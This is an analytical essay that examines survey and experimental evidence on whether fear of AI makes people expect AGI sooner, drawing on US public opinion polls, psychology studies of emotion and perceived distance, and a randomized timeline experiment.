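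They suggest that people find it easier to picture losing a job than human extinction, and may also dwell more on problems they could do something about. Another possibility is that people use the question about good and harm to express any complaint they have about AI. People who worried more, expected more harm or thought extinction more likely also tended to support a pause on some AI research. These answers had less robust links with support for regulation, except that people who expected more good than harm tended to oppose it.

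The weak association between worry and expecting superhuman AI leaves out worry that arises through beliefs about extinction, because the regression compares people who give the same answer about extinction. If someone becomes convinced that AI will surpass people, concludes that extinction is more likely, and starts to worry, the regression attributes the extra worry to their belief about extinction. A simple correlation between worry and expecting superhuman AI would include this indirect link.

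The question also doesn't measure timelines, because it was about whether AI would *ultimately* surpass people. Someone who is 90% sure that this will happen, but only in the 22nd century, would give a higher answer than someone with a much shorter timeline, who sees a 50% chance of it by 2030 and no chance afterwards.

The two extinction questions come closer to measuring timelines. At least 13% of adults must have thought extinction moderately likely within fifty years but not within ten. They may have expected advanced AI to arrive late, or to arrive soon and take decades to become deadly, but the poll doesn't show which.

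### AGI in two years, human-level AI in five

Between May and July 2023, the Sentience Institute, which studies public attitudes to AI, asked 1,099 American adults to guess how many years it would take to create the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). The questions were part of a supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, and the sample was chosen to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The median answers were two, five and five years, according to the institute.

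In the same survey, 48% of those with an opinion agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a close-to-neutral average answer of 3.86 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

The Sentience Institute left AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence undefined to learn how people understood the terms. The answers suggest that many people didn't use them as researchers do. Respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, which doesn't fit researchers' definition of AGI. Some may have taken "general" to mean a chatbot that can talk about anything.

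The medians also leave out everyone who thought the event would never happen. In Sweden, 72% of adults gave that answer about AGI. Americans may be less sceptical, but the median can be very early even when only a minority expect the event to happen at all.

Two other results suggest that "two years" was a loose answer. In the Rethink Priorities poll, more than twice as many people thought extinction moderately likely within fifty years as within ten. If Americans expected AGI by 2025 and thought any catastrophe would follow quickly, most of the fifty-year risk would fall in the first ten years. And when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a specific software milestone in spring 2026, the median member of the public gave a date seven years later than the median expert, so Americans don't seem to expect faster progress than experts on every measure. Many may have a general sense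 that AI is moving fast and turn it into a small number of years when asked.

Respondents to the supplement answered questions about both AGI dates and extinction, so their answers could show whether those who expected AGI sooner were more concerned. Pauketat and colleagues published correlations among their combined measures, such as perceived risk and trust in AI, and some single questions, such as support for uploading human minds to computers, but none involving the dates. The Sentience Institute nonetheless argues that if people expect advanced AI within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI legislation. That is plausible, but it assumes that expecting AI soon makes people want action.

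The data are public, so anyone could calculate the correlation between the dates people gave and their agreement with the statement about extinction. If 800 people gave a date, the 95% confidence interval for a weak correlation would be about ±0.07, narrow enough to detect a link much weaker than the −0.25 among AI safety leaders. As with the earlier surveys, it would be best to rank the dates and analyse the people who answered "never" separately.

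### Two trends after ChatGPT

The Sentience Institute ran its main AIMS survey in 2021 and again in April and May 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, report that Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. Their median estimate of the time until sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as happiness and suffering, fell from ten years to five.

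The evidence that people felt more threatened is stronger than the evidence that they expected sentient AI sooner, so the earlier date may not explain the rise in perceived threat. Of 93 comparisons between the two years in this report, nine were statistically significant, including the rise in perceived threat but not the earlier date for sentient AI.

A change in the instructions could also have lowered the median. In 2021, people were supposed to type 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was. In 2023, the codes were swapped. Someone who carelessly typed 0 to mean "now" would have been counted as "never" in 2021 and left out of the median, but would have been counted as zero years in 2023 and lowered it. Nobody knows how many people did this.

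Even if both changes were real, they may have happened to different people. In a group of 1,000 adults, for example, 200 might try ChatGPT, be impressed, and expect sentient AI sooner, while a different 200 read about deepfakes and job losses and feel more threatened. The group's average expected date would move earlier and its average sense of threat would rise, even though nobody became more worried because they expected sentient AI sooner.

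Media coverage is a plausible common cause of both short timelines and concern. Survey respondents reported significantly more exposure to stories and information about AI in 2023 than in 2021, and Pauketat and colleagues note that the media were emphasising both how fast AI was developing and how dangerous it might be. A single article could easily have changed a reader's mind about both.

During much of the same period, AI researchers came to expect AGI sooner, but their average risk estimate fell. So expecting AGI sooner doesn't reliably make people feel more threatened on its own, whatever caused that change in the public after ChatGPT.

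### Americans already expected advanced AI soon in 2018

The American public's timelines were already very short before ChatGPT. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely high-level machine intelligence was to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. Their chapter *High-level machine intelligence* reports median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When they combined the forecasts using the method from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the public gave a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

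Zhang and Dafoe gave a definition, so undefined terms can't explain these early dates. Their definition was less demanding than the 2016 survey's, which required machines to beat all humans at all tasks, but they doubted that this could explain such a large gap. A 2017 pilot study that asked about AI as capable as an average human gave similar results, with a median probability of 44% by 2027.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked what effect high-level machine intelligence would have on humanity in the long run. A third of respondents (34%) expected it to be harmful, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. About a quarter expected it to be good, and 18% didn't know. So although many respondents expected the technology soon, pessimism about it was fairly modest. The 12% understates how many people saw a serious risk, because respondents had to choose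 a single outcome.

The researchers again measured both beliefs in the same sample. The chapter reports a correlation of 0.69 between people's expected outcome and their support for developing the technology, but it does not give the correlation between expected outcome and forecast date.

The expected date barely moved between the two surveys. In 2018, a 50% chance by 2026 was eight years away, and the AIMS median of two years pointed to 2025. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it raises the possibility that people grew more concerned partly because a date they had long expected was getting closer. Testing this would require following the same people for several years.

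### Polls from 2025 and 2026

Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher at one of the leading companies publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Because that claim covers only ten years, anyone it persuaded would probably have adopted both a shorter timeline and a higher risk estimate.

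*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) may be about the same poll. These numbers are high, but they depend heavily on how the question is worded, as the table shows. The 2025 figure comes from a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, described by SmarterArticles.

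| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| YouGov, spring 2023 | Extinction from AI is somewhat or very likely, with no deadline | 44% |
| AIMS supplement, mid-2023 | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 48% |
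| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The first four figures in the last column all come from 2023, so the differences among them are not evidence that concern rose steeply. Those differences are much larger than the increase from 48% to 53% over the next two years. Deadlines probably explain part of the gap, since only the Rethink Priorities questions had them. The answer options also differed, and the AIMS figure leaves out people with no opinion.

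How respondents were recruited probably matters too. Rethink Priorities used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. In late 2024, the Sentience Institute gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 Prolific users and to 1,099 people recruited to match the census more fully. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found that the Prolific users felt less threatened by AI, averaging 4.47 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.72 for the other group. Differences in age, income, politics and contact with AI didn't explain the gap. Rethink Priorities adjusted its results for demographics, but its estimates of worry may still be somewhat low.

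The headline results from autumn 2026 are about danger and the pace of development, and none of them relates either to when people expect AGI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". These answers don't show when people expect AGI, because they depend on both how fast people think AI is moving and how fast they would like it to move. An enthusiast who expects AGI in 2028 could answer "about right", while someone who expects it in 2080 could say "too fast" because of deepfakes.

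Views about pace also seem to have changed less than the headline figures suggest. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 49% said AI development was too fast, but 19% weren't sure, whereas almost everyone in the 2026 poll picked one of the three answers. Without the people who weren't sure, the 2023 figure would have been about 60%.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI. If those advances made everyone expect AGI sooner, and expecting it sooner made people worry, concern should have risen among conservatives as well. Perhaps only liberals came to expect AGI sooner, or perhaps conservatives did too but heard more reassurance from politicians and commentators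 they trust. YouGov's figures can't show which, but they suggest that people's reactions to AI's progress depend on their politics.

### Which common causes could link dates and concern

A characteristic can help create a link between early dates and high concern only if people who have it tend to expect AGI sooner and worry more, or to expect it later and worry less. If a group tends to expect AGI later but worry more, including it in a survey will hide some of the link. The next table applies this to three characteristics. The first two rows use the Rethink Priorities poll, which measured whether people expect superhuman AI at all, so they are only a rough guide to dates. The third row uses the 2018 survey.

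| Group | Expectations of advanced AI | Attitude to it | Likely effect on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | Less likely to think AI will surpass people | Less likely to see any chance of extinction | Strengthens it |
| Women | Less likely to think AI will surpass people | Less likely to expect more good than harm | Weakens it |
| People with a technical background | Slightly later dates | More supportive of high-level machine intelligence | Strengthens it slightly |

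The pattern by age is less clear than the table suggests. The oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause in AI research, even though they thought extinction less likely. Bullock and colleagues similarly found that older people in the AIMS supplement were more likely to want AI development slowed. Older people may dislike AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. If so, age would strengthen a link between expected AGI dates and risk estimates but weaken one between those dates and general concern.

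Trust is more strongly related to perceived risk than any of these. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by averaging agreement that AI is likely to cause extinction and that it may harm the respondent, other Americans and future generations. This measure had a correlation of −0.43 with trust in AI systems and −0.39 with trust in the companies that make them, so people with more trust tended to see less risk. Only 23% of Americans trust those companies, according to Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*.

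Whether trust could link dates to risk depends on when trusting people expect AGI, which Bullock and colleagues didn't examine. If trusting people are mostly enthusiasts who expect it soon, trust would make later dates go with higher perceived risk. For example, a correlation of −0.3 between trust in AI and arrival year would by itself produce a correlation of −0.43 × −0.3, or about 0.13, between arrival year and perceived risk. Trust could also be a result of perceived risk, since people who think AI might kill them have good reason to distrust the companies that make it.

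How often people encounter AI seems to matter much less. Bullock and colleagues combined how often people interact with AI and how often they read or watch things about it into one measure, which had a correlation of only −0.11 with perceived risk. Even if this measure had a correlation of 0.5 with when people expect AGI, which would be surprisingly strong, it would contribute only about 0.05 to the correlation between expected dates and perceived risk.

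Measuring AI use and AI news together may hide opposite effects, though. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to write emails may come to see AI as harmless, while someone who reads about AI every day may become alarmed. The 2024 comparison of samples offers some evidence that the type of contact matters. Pauketat and colleagues' analysis implies that people who encountered AI more often felt less threatened, while people who reported more kinds of experience, such as reading a book about AI ethics or discussing AI with friends, felt more threatened. A survey that measured news and use separately could test whether news makes people both expect AGI sooner and worry more.

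A general tendency to worry about AI is probably the most important candidate. In October 2025, researchers at Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning, asked 403 American adults how concerned they were about 16 problems, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence. Travis M.'s *Study Report* found that all 120 pairs of concerns were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and that a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. Someone who is very concerned about AI plagiarising artists is therefore likely to be more concerned than average about superintelligence, although the arguments for the two worries have little in common.

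The personal characteristics in the study together explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned, but age, politics and self-rated knowledge of AI didn't predict overall concern. The finding about politics doesn't fit well with YouGov's, perhaps because the study averaged 16 concerns while YouGov asked only about the end of humanity.

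This general concern fits the Rethink Priorities finding that worry is most closely associated with expecting AI to do harm overall. It also means that much of the concern recorded in polls may have little to do with AGI. Quinnipiac University found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about future AI threatening humans, and AI doesn't have to be AGI to be useful for scams.

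General concern would produce a link with timelines only if concerned people also gave earlier dates. Some Swedish respondents tended to give early dates for everything, but none of these American surveys shows whether people who are concerned about everything AI might do also expect everything soon. The surveys also reported no measure of general anxiety, a tendency to worry about life as a whole, so they can't show whether anxious people are both more afraid of AI and more likely to feel that it is close.

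## Does fear make AGI seem nearer?

The American surveys can't show whether worry changes the year in which people expect AGI. Psychologists have often tested how emotion affects judgment, but rarely how it affects a predicted date, so anyone arguing that fear makes AGI seem nearer has to combine evidence from several kinds of experiment.

### Feelings and judgments of risk and benefit

People who rate a technology as risky usually rate it as less beneficial. This is odd, because activities that are dangerous and useless tend to get banned, so the risky ones that remain should mostly have large benefits. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people base both ratings on one overall feeling, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. Someone who dislikes nuclear power, for example, would judge it both dangerous and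 not worth having.

In their first experiment, 54 psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating, and the rest could take as long as they wanted. People with less time to reason should rely more on their feelings, which should make their risk and benefit ratings more strongly opposed. For a typical item, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. When the researchers instead correlated each student's ratings across the items, the difference was smaller (−0.45 and −0.33) and borderline significant.

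In the second experiment, more than 200 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about each. Every text covered only risks or only benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits.

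Individual answers were less consistent. The texts moved the rating they were about in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time. Still, two larger studies in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reproduced the overall pattern, so it seems solid. The explanation is less certain, because Finucane and colleagues report no measure of how the students felt and accept that their experiments don't rule out deliberate reasoning.

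None of this concerns dates, and it isn't obvious which way the affect heuristic would move them. Someone who dislikes a technology tends to rate its risk higher and its benefit lower because both ratings count against it, but an early arrival date isn't a criticism in the same way. Dislike could make AGI seem further off. Someone who hates AI-generated writing may think AI is both dangerous and bad at most things, and people who think it is that limited don't usually expect it to match humans soon. The affect heuristic would make people expect AGI sooner only if frightening things also seem closer.

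### Strong emotion makes events feel closer

Psychological distance is how far off something feels in time, in space, socially or in likelihood. In *Feeling Close*, Van Boven, Kane and colleagues (2010) tested whether emotion reduces it. In four of their six experiments, people in Colorado described an event either emotionally or in a detached, factual way and then rated how distant it felt. In a fifth, some students learned that they would soon have to dance alone in front of an audience, and others learned that they would only watch. The table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers mean the event felt more distant.

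| Event | People | Scale | Emotional description, or dancing | Neutral description, or watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An embarrassing moment at university | 40 | 1–10 | 4.90 | 6.66 |
| Last or next visit to the dentist | 63 | 1–9 | 5.00 | 6.11 |
| A coming event they dreaded or looked forward to | 84 | 1–9 | 4.57 | 6.02 |
| Dancing within 15 minutes | 50 | 1–10 | 3.64 | 4.88 |
| The Virginia Tech shootings, four days earlier | 34 | 1–9 | 3.35 | 4.60 |

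The differences are substantial, at roughly 0.5 to 0.85 standard deviations. But the samples were small, and small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

The remaining experiment tested whether people use their own emotions as a clue to how close an event is. All 24 students expected to dance in front of a camera and listened to recordings of whale songs while they waited. The experimenters told one group that whale songs can cause anxiety and told the other that the songs don't affect mental performance. In the second group, students with stronger negative emotions felt that the dancing was closer, with a correlation of −0.82 between emotion and distance. In the first group, where students could attribute their nerves to the songs, the correlation was 0.43 and not statistically significant. The difference is striking, but both groups were very small.

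In these results, emotional descriptions made dreaded and eagerly awaited events feel closer by almost the same amount, so the effect wasn't specific to fear. If the same is true of AGI, people who can't wait for it will also feel that it is near. The most frightened and the most excited survey respondents might then give the earliest dates, and the correlation between dates and worry could be close to zero even though emotion was affecting both groups.

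### Threat and physical distance

Other experiments suggest that threat affects perceived distance differently from other unpleasant emotions. The psychologists Shana Cole, Emily Balcetis and David Dunning (2013) found in *Affective Signals of Threat Increase Perceived Proximity* that people saw threatening things as physically closer than disgusting or neutral ones. In the first of their two studies, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *My, What Big Teeth You Have! Threatening Objects Appear Closer*, 101 students stood 156 inches from a live tarantula. Those who felt more threatened thought it was closer, while those who felt more disgusted thought it was further away.

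In the second study, 48 women each watched one of three videos of a man and then sat 132 inches from him. Women who had seen him talk about guns and pent-up aggression estimated the distance at 55 inches on average. The average was 78 inches for those who had seen him describe spitting in customers' food and 74 inches for those who had seen him talk about his classes. The threatening video reduced the estimate by about a quarter compared with the neutral one, although all three groups greatly underestimated the distance.

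A later experiment didn't find this effect. In *No cardiac phase bias for threat perception under naturalistic conditions* (2024), Klotzsche, Motyka and colleagues briefly showed 41 people threatening and harmless animals in virtual reality and asked them to point to where each animal had been. Over about 29,000 trials, people placed the threatening animals about two centimetres further away than the harmless ones, mostly because of one snake. People who were more afraid of the animals didn't place them closer.

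This experiment differed from the earlier ones in ways that could have affected the result. The snake was virtual and couldn't bite, and people who were afraid of animals could opt out. Klotzsche and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers mostly asked for spoken estimates, which people may adjust to match what they think the experimenter wants. If fear changes what people say about distance but not where they point, it could still affect surveys about AGI, because naming a year is also a stated estimate. But the change might then reflect what respondents think a frightened person ought to say.

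*Threat modulates perception of looming visual stimuli* reports another experiment, in which people expected approaching snakes and spiders to reach them sooner than butterflies and rabbits. The effect was larger among those who were more afraid. Of all these findings, this comes closest to showing that fear makes people predict an earlier date. But it concerns how people see an approaching object, while forecasting AGI should involve weighing evidence about when it will arrive.

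### Unlikely events seem later

Fear could also make AGI seem nearer by making it seem more likely. Experiments mentioned earlier suggest that a bad mood makes people think misfortunes are more likely. If likely events also seem nearer, a frightened person might expect AGI sooner.

Wakslak (2012), in *The where and when of likely and unlikely events*, tested the second step. Students imagined a friend who played ten rounds of poker and got four of a kind (very rare) in one round and a single pair (common) in another. They then guessed which round each hand came in. Among the 37 who gave usable answers, the average guess was round 5.2 for the rare hand and 3.5 for the common one, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Since the cards in one round don't affect the next, the students had no good reason to put the rare hand later.

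This experiment varied likelihood, not fear, and participants may have guessed its purpose because everyone was asked about both hands. The prediction came from construal level theory, which links different kinds of psychological distance with abstract thinking and has replicated poorly in recent tests. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a SIPS conference abstract, reports that 19 of 20 randomly chosen studies failed to replicate. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues also failed to reproduce the theory's central effect in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), although a reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, argues that considerable evidence still supports it. These failed replications concern abstract thinking, so they count only indirectly against the poker result.

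With AGI, unlike in poker, there is a good reason to link likelihood with time. If AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year until it does, the chance that it has arrived reaches 50% after about 34 years. If the yearly chance is 5%, that takes about 14 years. So anyone who raises their estimate of the yearly chance should give an earlier date. But fear would have this effect only if it made people think AGI was more likely to be built. Thinking that AGI would be more dangerous if built is no reason to expect it sooner.

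### Feeling that AGI is near and naming an earlier year

People can feel that an event is closer without changing their estimate of its date. Participants who rated how distant the Virginia Tech shootings felt had just read that the shootings took place four days earlier, but the emotional group still felt that the shootings were closer. Similarly, a person who has just watched a frightening film about AI might say that AGI feels "right around the corner" and still answer "2045" when asked for a year.

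Van Boven and colleagues tested this directly in the dancing experiment. They asked students how many minutes remained before the dance when the true answers were seven and one. The students who had to dance felt that the dance was closer than the observers did, but the two groups' estimates didn't differ significantly. The researchers conclude that strong emotion about events "does not make them seem objectively closer".

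This is the best evidence against the idea that fear leads people to name earlier dates for AGI, but it isn't strong. The experimenters had told everyone when the dancing would start, so nobody's estimate in minutes could be far off. With 50 people, the experiment also had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was fairly large, about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

The AI Impacts surveys suggest that many people make up a date for AGI when asked for one. People with no other basis for an answer may give a small number of years because AGI feels close. If so, fear would affect the general public's dates more than those of forecasters who have spent months on the question. This is a reasonable guess, but none of these experiments tested it.

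Fear might also make people expect AGI later, because they would prefer to think that what they dread is far away. Van Boven and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw unflattering versions of their past selves as more distant than flattering ones. In their own experiment, however, dreaded events felt closer than eagerly awaited ones, so any wishful thinking was outweighed. Wishful thinking may still affect expectations about AGI more than those about a dentist's appointment, because someone who is frightened of AGI can find an expert who says it is a century away.

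### Experiments that raised concern about AI

In large experiments, researchers have made people more concerned about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Some saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits.

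Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems that AI already causes. The headlines about catastrophe raised participants' concern about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about present harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about the present harms.

Their abstract reports effects on concern and none on when people expect AGI. Even if frightened participants had given earlier dates, fear might not have been the reason. A headline warning of extinction might lead readers to infer that AI is more advanced than they had thought, since newspapers seldom warn about things centuries away, and that inference alone could lead them to give earlier dates.

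The Harvard study has the same problem and a weaker design. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is by Greg Kestin, a physicist who teaches at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions.

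The median risk estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents chose from seven ranges instead of giving an exact number, so this rise is a move of only one range, up from "40–60%". Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one. The mean rose by only about six percentage points.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change was due to the arguments. Some people might have changed their answers because they were asked the same question twice. Others may have felt pressure to give a higher number after an hour with a speaker who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who stayed for the second may have been more easily persuaded. Comparing the audience with people at an unrelated talk would have helped account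 for the effect of asking twice, but not for social pressure.

The survey didn't ask when AGI would arrive or how afraid people were, so the study can't show whether people came to expect AGI sooner. It asked for their risk estimate, their confidence in it, whether AI risk should be a global priority, their occupation and how much they already knew about the arguments. A shift towards earlier dates wouldn't by itself have raised people's risk estimates much, because the risk question had no deadline and told people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference.

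### Learning the arguments could change both beliefs

People who hear about AI risk may come to expect AGI sooner and also think it more dangerous because they have learned something relevant to both. For example, someone might learn that AI already does much of the work of AI research. They would then have reason to expect faster progress, and so earlier AGI. They would also have reason to expect less time to test each system before the next one arrives, and so a higher risk of catastrophe. They might be frightened as well, but the fear needn't have affected either estimate.

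The Harvard results fit this explanation in one respect. Among attendees who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60% moved to a higher range, and the mean estimate rose by 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, 22% moved up and the mean rose by three points. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. People who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. But newcomers may be more easily swayed by a confident speaker or a worried audience, so this pattern doesn't show that the arguments themselves persuaded them.

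Kestin and Soares also found that people who raised their risk estimates tended to become more confident in them, with a correlation of 0.29. They take this as evidence that people were updating their beliefs. The evidence is weak, because fear or being in a room full of people who agree could also make someone more confident.

There is also some evidence against the idea that learning the arguments raises risk estimates. Before the event, attendees who knew a lot about the arguments didn't give significantly higher estimates than newcomers. Selection could explain this, because newcomers who spend an evening at a talk about extinction are probably more worried than most people who know little about AI risk. Among the AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, those who knew more about the arguments did tend to give higher estimates, though this may be because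 concerned experts read more.

If concerned people do read more, worry could lead them to expect AGI sooner without distorting their judgment. A person who becomes anxious about AI might start following AI news, meet people who expect AGI by 2030 and find their evidence convincing. This would be reverse causation, because the worry came first, but the person would have changed their forecast for good reasons. An experiment that measured forecasts ten minutes after frightening people would miss this effect.

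### How strong the case for reverse causation is

The evidence that fear itself makes people expect AGI sooner is weak. There is fairly good evidence that emotion makes events feel closer, but little that it changes the dates people predict for them. No experiment discussed here has frightened people about AI and then reported whether the fear changed when they expected AGI.

A rough calculation shows how much fear could matter if the effect were real. Suppose that being frightened moved people's dates for AGI earlier by 0.6 standard deviations, which is about the size of the effect on felt distance. If half of a group were frightened and half calm, the correlation between fear and arrival year would be:

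0.6 / √(0.6² + 4) ≈ 0.29, with a negative sign because more fear goes with an earlier year

However, how much people fear something doesn't always match how likely they think it is. In the study of illnesses by Ferrer and colleagues, the strongest correlation between the two was about 0.5. If the same were true of AI, and fear were the only link between dates and risk estimates, the correlation between dates and risk estimates would be about −0.29 × 0.5, or −0.14. That is a little over half of the −0.25 among AI safety leaders. But if only a quarter of fear's effect on how far away AGI feels carried over to the dates people give, the correlation would be about −0.04, and most surveys would be too small to detect it.

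The surveys also suggest any effect is modest. The most worried forecasters in the 2022 tournament didn't make unusually extreme short-range forecasts, and the dates Swedes predicted for AGI correlated at least as strongly with the dates they predicted for AI's benefits as with those for unemployment or damage to democracy. In 2018, Americans already expected advanced AI very soon, although only about a third thought it would be harmful. None of these surveys measured fear directly, so a small effect is still possible, particularly among people who haven't thought much about when AGI might arrive.

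### An experiment that would test it

If fear itself makes people expect AGI sooner, any sufficiently frightening material should lead them to give earlier dates, even if it contains no information about AI progress. Such material should have no effect if people change their dates only when they have a reason to.

Researchers could test this by adapting Van Boven and colleagues' method. Everyone would read the same short story in which people lose control of an AI system. The story would mention no year, real companies or recent advances. A random half would then describe the events vividly, as if living through them, and the other half would describe them in a detached way. Both groups would have the same information, so a difference in when they expected AGI would be hard to attribute to what they had learned.

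Researchers would then define AGI clearly and ask for the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving, allowing "never" as an answer. They should ask separately how near AGI *feels*, because the two answers may differ. They should also ask when something unrelated will happen, such as the first human landing on Mars. If frightened people also gave earlier dates for Mars, the exercise would have made the future in general seem closer, not just AGI.

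A manipulation check would show whether the vivid descriptions frightened people. In a follow-up to the embarrassment experiment, emotional descriptions raised average emotional intensity only from 1.32 to 1.68 on a five-point scale, so the AI story might need to be considerably more disturbing. Van Boven and colleagues ran that check on separate participants because they worried that asking people about their emotions might weaken the emotions' influence, and the same precaution would make sense here.

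Two further groups would help to explain any effect. One could vividly describe a wonderful future with AI, which would show whether excitement changes people's predicted dates for AGI as much as fear does. The other could vividly describe a frightening flood. If this group also predicted earlier dates, general anxiety would be enough to produce the effect, without fear of AI itself.

The experiment would need many more people than the experiments on felt distance. It would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,570 for an effect of 0.1. Hoes and Gilardi recruited enough people for that. Ranking the dates would be best, as with the survey data.

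A short writing exercise can't reproduce years of worry. Even if the exercise had no effect on when participants expect AGI, lasting worry might still have one by affecting what people read and whom they talk to. Researchers could get some indication of whether this happens by asking the same participants several months later when they expect AGI and how much AI news they have followed since.

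## Telling people that transformative AI is near: an experiment and its limits

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, 2025) came closest to directly testing whether an early date causes worry. Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would put people out of work, starting in 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group received no date.

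UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release from Menon's university, describes the survey, which ran in March 2024. All three texts said that experts expected AI and robotics to be able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were about job loss. They also rated policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

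Menon and Zhang found that shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for these policies. Taken together, the three groups that had read a text were more concerned than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies. According to the press release, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry by itself. If nearness causes worry, that text should have had the weakest effect.

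The combined result shows that reading about AI replacing workers raised concern, but it doesn't show that the date mattered, because everyone who read a text learned both a date and a list of threatened professions. Isolating the effect of the date requires comparing people who read different dates, and those comparisons mostly showed no difference.

### Conflicting accounts of the results

The press release contradicts itself on whether shorter timelines made people more worried. It first reports that they made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, but later that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were "not significantly more alarmed" than those given distant dates. The first statement is also hard to reconcile with the article's abstract.

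Part of the conflict may come from mixing up two comparisons. The table uses invented effects on worry, in standard deviations, and assumes four equal groups of 610. The third column shows the smallest difference that would be statistically significant.

| Comparison | Invented difference in worry | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 text and control | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 2030 text and control | 0.09 | 0.11 |
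| 2060 text and control | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| All three texts and control | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 2026 text and 2060 text | −0.07 | 0.11 |

These numbers match the reported pattern. Only the 2060 text has a significant effect by itself, the combined effect is significant because it draws on more people, and the 2026 and 2060 groups don't differ significantly. The 0.07 and 0.09 could be described as people becoming "slightly more anxious" than the control group, but not than people who read a later date. The abstract deserves more weight than the press release, and it doesn't support the idea that nearer dates were more worrying.

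The 2060 result may also be a fluke. Even if no text had any effect, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one of the three comparisons against the same control group would look significant. The result therefore doesn't establish that distant dates worry people more than near ones.

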